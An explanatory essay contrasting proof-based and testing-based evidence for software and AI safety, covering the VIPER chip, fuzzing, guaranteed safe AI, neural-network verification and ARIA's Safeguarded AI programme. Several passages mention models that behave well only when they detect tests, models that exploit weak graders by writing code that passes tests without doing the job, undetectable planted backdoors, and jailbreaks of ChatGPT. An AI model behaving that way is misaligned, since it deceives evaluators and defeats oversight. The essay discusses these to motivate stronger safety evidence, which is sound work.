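# How proof-based and testing-based safety cultures disagree about evidence for AI

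## Formal proof, testing and certification, and how their quarrel began

Since decades before modern AI, engineers have disagreed about what evidence shows that a computer system is safe enough to use. Some want a mathematical proof that the system has a stated property, while others want measurements, a disciplined way of working and a record of use without accidents. The disagreement now extends to AI. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose to give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. A verifier would derive the guarantee from an exact statement of what counts as safe and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The people who assess the most capable AI models today mostly run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do and inform decisions about training or release.

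The two camps are tendencies in what people learned to trust and what they use first. Many engineers belong to both, so "cultures" is a convenient but slightly misleading name.

### One small program

Take a program that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers. It receives *low* and *high*, adds them, halves the sum, rounds down and returns the result, *mid*. Search routines take this step all the time: to find a name in a sorted list they look at the middle entry, throw away the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. The exact statement of the property that somebody wants to prove or test is the specification. A reasonable one here is that whenever 0 ≤ *low* ≤ *high*, the program returns a number with *low* ≤ *mid* ≤ *high*. (A program that returned *low* every time would satisfy it too, so even in this tiny case a good deal hangs on what the specification leaves out.)

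A tester runs the program and sees that inputs 2 and 8 give 5, 7 and 8 give 7, and 0 and 0 give 0. To run many such tests, she writes a test harness, which is code that feeds inputs to the program and checks whether it failed. She may also use fuzzing, which runs the program on many semi-random inputs to try to make it fail.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a stated property for every input the model allows. For the midpoint the proof is short. Since *low* ≤ *high*,

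2·*low* ≤ *low* + *high* ≤ 2·*high*,

and halving gives a number between *low* and *high*. Rounding down cannot push it below *low*, because *low* is itself a whole number. That disposes of infinitely many pairs at once.

Verifiers often write such a claim as a Hoare triple, {A} π {B}, where π is the program and A and B are formulas. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) defines this to mean that if π runs in a state where A is true, and if it halts, B will be true afterwards. A program that never halts therefore satisfies every triple, so verifiers have to prove termination separately. Programs with loops also require an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, which someone has to guess before the proof can start. Proofs about real software run to many thousands of lines, so verifiers rely on a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof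 only if every step follows. The kernels of Lean and Rocq, two systems for writing such proofs, are examples.

Suppose the midpoint program runs on a machine that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest is 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 1,500,000,000, their sum does not fit and wraps round to −1,294,967,296, so the program returns −647,483,648. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes whole numbers of unlimited size. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the real system, including the specification, the model of the environment and the checker. Here the model of arithmetic was wrong. A verifier who models 32-bit arithmetic will find that the proof fails. The verifier can then change the program to compute *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2, in which no intermediate result exceeds *high*, and prove that the new version is correct.

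It is safer to use an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so that whatever is safe in the model is also safe in the real system. The unlimited integers were not an over-approximation because they left out the wrap-around.

The three hand-picked tests also missed the fault. A fuzzer that drew both numbers evenly from the whole range would trigger it on about half its attempts. A fuzzer whose inputs matched those of a customer whose lists never exceed a million entries would never trigger it, and the faulty program works perfectly for that customer. Engineers use the term "operational profile" for the inputs and conditions a system will meet in use and how often each occurs.

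Certification is a formal judgement by an authority or independent assessor that a system may be used, based on required evidence. For the midpoint program, the assessor's file might hold the requirement and its reviewers' names, the test results, the compiler version, the permitted list length, the faults users reported in earlier releases, and a proof if anyone wrote one. In aviation and several other industries, standards specify much of what such a file must contain. Some regimes call for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. An assessor who signs accepts a residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned measures and evidence have been taken into account. The procedure allows proof, but certification engineers lean towards tests and process because those have filled most of the files they have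 judged.

### Dijkstra's remark

A proof covers every case in its model, whereas a passed test shows only that the system worked in the cases tried. A single failed test establishes that a bad case exists, however many later tests pass.

Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist who campaigned for a mathematical approach to programming, wrote in his *Notes on Structured Programming* of April 1970 that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Verifiers know the line well. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has spent a decade on fuzzing, quotes it and calls it an obvious fact.

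Exhaustive testing is the one exception to Dijkstra's remark. On a machine with 8-bit signed numbers, the midpoint program has 8,256 permitted input pairs, and passing tests on all of them would prove that it meets its specification on that machine. With 32 bits there are about 2.3 billion billion pairs, which would take 73 years to test at a billion tests a second. Dijkstra's remark also leaves open how much confidence a long run of passed tests deserves. That is a statistical question, and certification engineers have had to answer it whether or not a proof was available.

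### Who reads the proof?

By the late 1970s program verification was an ambitious research field, but its critics said it had not produced a single verified working system. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that verification would never do for software what proof does for mathematics. They argued that mathematicians do not accept a theorem just because a proof has been published. They come to believe it as colleagues read the proof, doubt it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, reached contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find the error in either. A third group then obtained another proof that supported the American result, and the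 Japanese group went back to reconsider.

Mathematicians discuss and check one another's proofs, but program verifications don't get this scrutiny. They are long and shallow, and people don't sketch them out for friends. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis therefore argued that people can only believe them blindly or not at all.

They had other arguments, which do not depend on this sociology. A customer's wants are informal and a program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step that no proof covers. In real projects, people revise the specification after seeing the program fail, and the program after rereading the specification, until the two no longer check each other independently. Software also changes constantly, and they saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. They also feared that a stamp reading "VERIFIED" would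 make designers overconfident. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, had left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they thought verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues called the likely outcome the Titanic effect: the more firmly the designer believes that a system cannot fail, the worse the failure when it comes. They wanted reliability, in the sense that bridge builders use the word, rather than perfection.

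Verifiers thought the picture was unfair. In *Letter to the Editor*, a later note on a reply he sent in 1979, a verification researcher says the paper made excellent observations, but objects that it contrasted sensible engineering without any verification with a view that only the most naive verifiers held. He adds that there were, unfortunately, quite a few of those. The charge of exaggeration has persisted, and Lipton took the title of *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) from a complaint that reached him when the paper was chosen for a volume of computer science classics.

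The three critics' central prediction failed. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees with them that acceptance is social but says they misjudged "where the social process would end up". In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem, and the kernel of Coq (now called Rocq) checked all of it. Nobody needs to read every line of such a proof. People can instead scrutinize the statement of the theorem and the kernel, which is small and shared by thousands of users.

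Verified working systems also exist, though the work they require supports part of the 1979 complaint. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and around 165,000 lines of proof, according to figures Donaldson collects, and re-verifying it after one feature was added took about a person-year. He thinks the argument about modified programs will lose much of its force if AI systems can repair proofs automatically. The argument about the informal step still has its full force because, he writes, a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

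### Fetzer and the physical machine

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures suited to deductive proof, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. He argued that people can learn what a causal model will do only from experience, and that verification was therefore "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform.

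The midpoint program illustrates his point. A verifier can add 32-bit arithmetic to the model, then the compiler, then the circuit diagram, and each addition closes a real gap. But no addition to the model can close the gap between the diagram and a particular piece of silicon, which can overheat or wear out.

Ten researchers answered in a furious letter, which the same journal printed in March 1989 under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. They wrote that Fetzer had built a straw man, that he cited almost none of the field's literature, and that many papers in it carefully described the limits of proof. Fetzer replied that he had found the quest for certainty in the writings of Dijkstra and of Tony Hoare, another founder of the field. He then softened the dispute by distinguishing "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to causal systems, from "relative" verification,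 which can apply to them but is not conclusive. He explained that he objected to people who pursue verification in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Neither believed that a mathematical proof could keep a chip from burning out. They disagreed about whether anyone in the field had promised that it could, and by then an advertisement for a British microprocessor had very nearly done so.

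### VIPER

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence research station, designed the VIPER chip for uses in which a fault could kill people. A 1988 advertisement described it as the first microprocessor on sale with both a formal specification of its behaviour and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". NASA commissioned a review of the evidence, which Brock and Hunt (1991) carried out level by level in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

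The designers had described the chip at four levels of detail, from the effect of a single instruction down to the logic gates, and meant to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. The table shows the state in which Brock and Hunt found those proofs.

| Link in the chain | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to "major states" (the phases of executing an instruction) | Proof by hand | Invalid: the lower description contained errors |
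| The same link, with corrected descriptions | Machine-checked proof, over a million elementary steps | Complete, but the final argument for the hardware did not use it |
| Instructions to functional blocks | Machine-assisted analysis | Unfinished |
| Functional blocks to gates | "Intelligent exhaustion" | Nobody proved that the tests covered every case |

Intelligent exhaustion was an attempt to prove a circuit correct by testing that covered every possible input, a possibility Dijkstra's remark left open. A simulator ran the gate-level circuit beside the block-level description and compared their outputs. To save time, the engineers fed in "unknown" values. If one input of an AND gate is low, the output is low whatever the other input is, so a single run covers both values of the other input. The team ran more than 6,000 patterns but never showed that together they covered every possible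 input. The 32-bit arithmetic unit was too big for the method in any case, so the team checked it in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering argument for the whole.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER was verified "in the traditional hardware engineering sense", meaning extensively simulated and informally checked, but not formally verified. They still admired the work, and judged that the team had specified the chip's behaviour more thoroughly than traditional engineering would have allowed.

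Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, who did the machine-checked work, had already warned against the publicity. According to a news report that Windley (1990) passed on by email, she wrote that such claims "could have catastrophic results" if readers took them to mean that design failure was impossible. The ministry called it a matter of interpretation. Charter Technologies, which sold software tools for the chip, sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation. The ministry denied the allegation. Charter ceased trading in May 1991. That month a defence minister told Parliament that theoreticians were debating how far VIPER was "proved" in a formal mathematical sense, and that this should not detract from the achievement (Hansard, 1991).

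Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh who followed the affair closely, took it as evidence of a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means in *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991). *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes the two main conceptions, which are formal proof, with the authority of logic, and rigorous argument, with the authority of mathematics. The hand proof in the table was a rigorous argument of the kind that mathematicians routinely accept from one another. Cohn's was a formal proof, and it exposed blunders that the hand proof had missed. In one, the specification had the chip checking for an illegal instruction by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. That counts in favour of mechanical checking, though a tester might point out that the blunders never reached the hardware, because the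 designers had drawn up that level only for the proof.

MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) widens the story to the whole history of computers and proof. Brian Hayes, reviewing it for American Scientist (2002), found MacKenzie undogmatic about whether proof is an exercise in deduction or a way for people to reach consensus. But according to its publisher, Penguin Random House, the book does argue that mechanical proof does not remove the need to trust collective human judgement. Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, reached a similar view as an engineer. In his foreword to the NASA report, he concedes Fetzer's point about physical devices and mentions that his team put almost as much effort into guarding against hardware breakdown as into getting the design right.

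### From proof to fuzzing and back

Donaldson has worked for years on both proof and testing, and his memoir of November 2026 is candid about what he missed in each. From 2003 to 2015 he worked mainly on formal methods. His largest project was GPUVerify, a tool for proving that programs on graphics processors are free of data races, in which two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. Thousands of threads run at once, so the tool examined an arbitrary pair and over-approximated what all the others might do. This made the proofs feasible, but GPUVerify raised false alarms where safety depended on values that other threads had written, and at first glance users could not tell these alarms from real faults.

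When he gave talks about the tool, people often asked whether the compiler could be trusted. That was a question about the trusted base, and pursuing it took him out of the field. An undergraduate he had recruited built a fuzzer for compilers of OpenCL, a language for graphics processors. It found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial products, with no false alarms, and developers fixed what it found. His next fuzzer, GraphicsFuzz, found faults in every combination of graphics chip and driver that the group tried. One fault let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. Google bought the resulting company in 2018 and used the method to strengthen the test suite that drivers for the Vulkan graphics standard must pass, a modest form of certification. Whenever the fuzzer broke a driver that had already passed, it revealed a gap in the suite that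 engineers could fill with a new test.

He values fuzzing because it copes with millions of lines of code and finds faults that somebody cares about. He objects that it gives no guarantee, and also that the field measures success by the number of bugs found. That measure is shaky because the number depends as much on how reliable the software already was as on how good the fuzzer is. He missed the rigour of formal methods and kept returning to small problems where scale was not an obstacle. In 2026 he returned to formal methods in earnest, with a project to build verified software for serving large language models, because AI systems had become good at writing proofs that a checker can accept or reject.

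Proof and testing also depend on each other more than the old polemics suggested. Fuzzing requires a way to tell when an output is wrong, and testers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. The language that GraphicsFuzz tested leaves numerical precision so loose that no single correct picture exists. Donaldson's group therefore altered each program in ways that should not change the picture, and looked for pictures that changed anyway. Donaldson points out that the rule that the pictures should match is a partial specification. Showing that an alteration is harmless amounts to proving a small theorem about the language.

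Testing has also helped proof. His group fuzzed commercial tools that hardware companies rely on to prove two circuit designs equivalent before they sign off a chip, and found cases in which the tools "proved" something false. The vendors have since fixed these errors. The designers of CHERI, a family of processor architectures with built-in security protections, combined the two approaches. They wrote machine-checked proofs of key security properties, as the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper describes, and used the same rigorous methods to support an otherwise traditional design process.

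## The case for requiring proof

The VIPER team tried to prove that a chip matched its description. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want a much broader guarantee, covering what an AI system will do to the world around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes their case most fully. Its seventeen authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and several specialists in formal verification.

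Supporters of requiring proof compare AI to aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, which have to pass strict safety certification. Some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. Supporters argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer should have to show that the system is safe, with evidence good enough for high confidence. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that failures fell below 0.4% per decade only after engineers understood the theory better.

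### What would count as a guarantee

The definition of guaranteed safe AI sets conditions for the safety specification, the world model and the verifier. The specification has to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should over-approximate those effects where feasible. The verifier has to show that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

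An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A world model *m* takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result is in a range people have agreed to permit.

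The world model returns a set of distributions because it has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. A single distribution is enough to describe the roll of a die. The right probabilities for a pedestrian's behaviour may be unknown (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), so the model lists a range of possible behaviours and the verifier has to check the specification against each one.

Suppose a drone flies along a line with a fence at 100 metres. Each second it moves up to 3 metres in either direction, and then the wind pushes it. The specification requires that it never reach the fence. Up to the 95-metre mark the drone may move freely, and beyond the mark a controller flies it back by the full 3 metres. The world model allows any push of up to 1 metre and gives no probabilities. From 95 metres or less, the furthest the drone can get in the next second is 95 + 3 + 1 = 99 metres. From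 between 95 and 99 metres, the furthest it can get is 99 − 3 + 1 = 97 metres. A drone that starts at or below 99 metres therefore stays there, and the verifier has a yes-or-no proof. The proof holds however the drone chooses its moves below the 95-metre mark, even if a neural network that nobody understands chooses them.

Real wind has gusts, but the world model might put the chance of a push above 1 metre at no more than one in a billion each second. The verifier can then add up the chances over the 3,600 seconds of an hour's flight and prove that the probability of the drone reaching the fence is at most 3.6 in a million. This is a sound bound, meaning that the true probability within the model cannot be higher. If the world model is a weather simulator too complicated for either argument, the verifier can simulate flights and count the crashes. Its estimate approaches the model's true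 figure as it runs more simulations, but may still be too low whenever it stops.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof, a sound bound or an estimate that converges as a guarantee. They also grade verifiers on a single scale that includes both testing and proof.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
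| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Fuzzes the system from outside, adapting its inputs to the responses |
| 5 | Fuzzes the system while also watching its internal states |
| 6 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Does the same, but starts where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | Also gives, whenever it stops, the share of cases still uncovered |
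| 9 | Establishes a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does so with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The paper requires level 8, 9 or 10 for a strong guarantee. This is slightly at odds with its definition, which allows an estimate that is right only in the limit, and such an estimate belongs at level 6 or 7. A system could therefore meet the definition without having what the paper calls a strong guarantee.

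The other two components, world models and specifications, are also ranked by level. World models range from level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data, through black-box simulators and causal models audited by experts, to models verified against the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. The lowest levels of specification rely on the intuitions of human judges and on plain-English rules that another AI interprets. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, and level 7 is a complete account of everything people might want in any context. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling a sensor very strictly and the people around it loosely.

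### Why not just test more?

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, chosen from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible answers of 100 tokens, and as many prompts of that length. Testers can try almost none of them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

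A tester can answer that tests only need to cover the inputs that users will send. The faulty midpoint program never failed the customer with short lists. But this defence assumes that inputs arrive more or less by chance, and an attacker would choose the huge numbers that break the program. When people or other AI systems are trying to break a model's safeguards, a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of what they will find, because they may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were. Theory shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a fault in a model that no feasible amount of testing will reveal to a person who does not know the trigger.

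Conditions of use also drift away from test conditions without any attacker. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a safety record from the early years would then no longer apply. Powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues say engineers should assume such drift will happen. A more troubling possibility is that a model detects features found only in tests and behaves well only when they are present. Test results alone cannot rule this out, because they would look the same either way.

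Drift can invalidate a world model too. Proponents of proof can respond that a written model states its assumptions, so engineers can compare them with what actually happens. The 2024 proposal includes a monitor that makes this comparison while the system runs and hands control to a trustworthy backup when the model turns out to be wrong. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can write a good enough model.

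These proponents of proof also accept empirical evidence. They ask for a safety case with numbers in it, using "either or both empirical and theoretical arguments". If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they accept that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. (This is generous, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over that distance.) They also accept arguments that combine measurements. If two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in a thousand, and miss them independently, both will miss the same person once in a million. That result depends heavily on the misses being independent, which they might not be, since darkness or fog might defeat both detectors.

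Some advocates of proof want research on both cheap evaluations and expensive proofs, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive and society will need the best protection available at that time. They object to evaluations partly because thorough tests are expensive and must be repeated for each new model, which tempts developers to test less thoroughly. Specifications and verification tools cost more at the start, but these advocates hope that later systems could reuse them cheaply. That depends on new systems resembling old ones closely enough for the specifications to still apply.

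### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis complained in 1979 that nobody would want to read a program verification. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, base their case in *Provably safe systems* (2023) on the fact that nobody has to, because a computer can check the proof. They explain that finding a proof means searching a space of symbol strings that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, while checking one is quick. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

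If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem holds even if the proof's author is incompetent, corrupt or an AI system with hostile aims. In their scheme, AI is "allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker".

A sceptic can check a proof by running the checker themselves, whereas someone who reads a company's test report has to trust that the company ran the tests, chose them fairly and reported the failures, and that the model did not behave better during the tests than it would in use. Dalrymple and colleagues think independent checking could be useful between rivals, and compare it with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing.

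Some trust remains necessary. The parties have to agree that the theorem states what they want, and know that it is about the system in front of them. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current thesis of a British research programme described below, lists the second requirement as an unsolved problem.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build an infrastructure on checked proofs. Its basic unit is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a proof that running it will meet certain specifications, and hardware would run only code that has one. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. Under their proposal, the design software would need a proof that the virus was safe for humans before producing it, the synthesis machine would need a proof before making the DNA, and the drones would need one before taking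 off. If one of these checks failed, the others would still be in place.

In their paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people in all areas. They base their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful and malicious AI will find and exploit.

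The theorem supports a slightly weaker claim. If a property can't be proved from the axioms, then something that fits the axioms violates it, but this need not be the real system. The axioms may describe the system too loosely, as when a model of the drone allows hurricanes that never occur where it flies. For a finite machine with a complete description, the lack of any proof would mean the system is unsafe, because a proof could in principle list every case. But such a proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store. People who fail to find a proof have therefore learned only that they can't rule out that the system is unsafe, though that may be reason enough for caution when they face an intelligent opponent.

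Much of the 2023 argument rested on a forecast that AI would soon write such proofs by itself. At the time, the best system could prove 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath. The forecast has held up well, which is why Donaldson returned to formal methods in 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro were less sure about another step, in which an AI system turns what it has learned into ordinary, readable code. An AI that could do this for all its knowledge might already have to be an AGI, in which case the method would arrive too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's internal workings and extract the algorithms.

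### What can be proved about a neural network today

They wanted readable code because they thought language models' internals were "far too messy" to verify easily. But there is a research field devoted to verifying neural networks directly, and its results show how much that approach can achieve.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition of verification. The verifier is given a network Φ, a set X of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph, and a set S of unsafe outputs, such as wrong labels. It tries to prove that Φ(x) is outside S for every x in X. This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases and most computer scientists think none exists. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that they never prove a false claim but sometimes fail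 to prove a true one.

Neural network verifiers can over-approximate a network's possible outputs. Suppose a network copies an input between 0.4 and 0.6 into two neurons and subtracts one neuron from the other. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron can conclude only that the output lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so it cannot show that the output stays below 0.15. It therefore splits the input range into two pieces, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6. Each piece gives an output between −0.1 and 0.1, which proves that the output stays below 0.15. The best tools track tighter bounds and run on graphics processors, but the number of pieces can still double with every round of splitting.

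*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen such tools performed in July 2026. Each problem had a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool had to prove the property or produce an input that violates it. The table lists some of the tasks.

| Network | What the tools had to prove or refute | Parameters |
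|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone controller | The controller is stable within a stated region | 275 |
| Sentence classifier for chatbot safety | Every point in a box around a sentence's numerical representation gets the right class | 4,000 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | The turn advice meets set conditions over a range of flight states | 13,000 |
| Small vision transformers | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 |
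| Image classifiers with 100 classes | The label stays the same under small changes to the pixels | 2.5–3.8 million |
| VGG-16 image classifier | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values change slightly | 138 million |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. But the people who set the problems had often fitted them to the tools. For example, the vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had been shrunk by their proposers to two or three layers to make verification possible. These small models classified about 60% of images correctly.

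Obtaining guarantees also reduces accuracy and takes computing time. One contributor trained image classifiers to be easy to verify. The most accurate one on small colour images got 85% right, but a verifier could certify only 60% of its answers against changes of 2/255 per pixel. Verification timed out on 14% of that network's cases, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The organisers still call neural-network verification "an open problem".

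The competition also shows that "verified" can mean different things. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did this once, and one unfinished entry did it 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. Many tools analyze the network as if it used exact real numbers, when it actually runs on rounded ones, which is the same problem the midpoint program had. The competition also does not yet require a tool to back its verdict with a proof that a small checker can accept, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Until it does, people who rely on a verdict have to trust the large program that produced it, so the argument from distrust does not apply.

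Language models are even harder to verify. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains that sentences have no natural neighbours like the slightly altered pixels that surround an image. The verifier's ranges also widen at every attention layer, where the model relates tokens to one another, until they are too wide to be useful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main verification methods still work only for small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

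*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is already possible to prove a lower bound on the chance that a full-sized language model will give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The method treats the possible answers as branches of a tree, and the probability of each answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A search that favours suspicious branches collects answers that a classifier or a human moderator judges harmful. The sum of their probabilities is the lower bound.

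A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on how dangerous the model is. A lower bound proves that the model is at least a certain amount dangerous, which a failed test also shows, but less precisely. To prove an upper bound in the same way, the search would also have to account for nearly all the harmless answers, and there are far too many. Nazeri and colleagues therefore calculate their upper bounds from sampled answers, with a statistical confidence level.

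### Checking what comes out

For these reasons, most proposals verify the network's outputs or the software around it rather than the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI at the centre to be built in any way. Its outputs take effect only after the verifier has approved them, just as the drone's controller overrode whatever was choosing the moves when the drone was near the fence.

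Advocates of requiring proof give the example of translating old programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier then has to prove that the new program behaves like the old one and is free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model covers only the inputs the program may receive and the powers an attacker has. If the proof fails, nobody uses the translation, whether the model was careless or malicious.

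Self-driving cars show another advantage. Engineers can specify that the vehicle as a whole must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means for its camera software to recognise one correctly.

Another argument for requiring proof is that a model of the world may be simpler than an AI that acts skilfully in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The argument's proponents admit that this is an empirical question and that the answer may differ between domains.

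The case for requiring proof is weakest for open-ended conversation. Suppose the specification is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and on many facts about that person's life, so the world model would have to be enormous. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues raise both difficulties themselves. In an appendix, they offer a formal definition of harm, roughly that an action harms if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and another action would have led to a better one. They call the definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

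The case for requiring proof is strongest where the AI's output is a formal object, such as a program or a circuit, or where a narrow physical limit covers most of the danger. Some proponents suggest starting with computers that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists program synthesis with verification and world models with formal guarantees as research areas.

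### Safeguarded AI changes course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice that has involved the 2024 paper's authors. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, initially directed the programme, and co-author Nora Ammann has since taken over.

As Ammann summarises the original thesis from early 2024, the programme would show that the most capable AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The programme had three parts: tools for writing world models and specifications, machine-learning research to produce AI that could use those tools, and applications in areas such as energy and supply chains.

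In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the latest four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations. He now thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for, and that he would probably select no team. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for the work into the tools instead.

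Dalrymple also saw a use for those tools in training AI models. AI companies train models on automatically graded tasks, and models learn to exploit weak graders, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. He argued that a proof checker is much harder to exploit because the code has to be correct in all cases, not only the tested ones. This is true only to the extent that the specification is right, but it gives companies a commercial reason to train models that are good at verification.

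ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. It had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carries much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. But ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that progress had been so fast that it falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, at least in time to matter.

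AI has become good at formal work sooner than the programme's designers expected, but a rule requiring powerful AI to pass through a verifier is now further from being adopted. Dalrymple said that his conviction in the vision was unchanged. However, a gatekeeper would have limited the AI itself, while his leading idea for a first demonstration under the new aims, a formally verified firewall, protects a power grid or water system against attackers who use AI and leaves the AI unverified.

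The May 2026 thesis makes this change explicit. It promises open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs, starting with cybersecurity. The precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components withstood expert attackers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. That approach stayed small because it took so much human effort, and Ammann expects AI to remove much of it. She also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, what people must still take on trust will mostly be the specifications and the assumptions around them, so part of the money goes to helping people write and audit these.

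She leaves open how much AI can contribute before its own reliability becomes the limit. This matters most where an AI helps write the specification as well as the proof. In its 2026 funding call, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and separate teams to carry out adversarial evaluation.

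## The case for tests, process and service records

Computers have helped fly airliners since the 1980s, and regulators approved most of their software without mathematical proof. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the same period. Certification engineers take this as evidence that tests, disciplined work and learning from experience can make complicated software safe enough to use.

### How regulators approve airborne software

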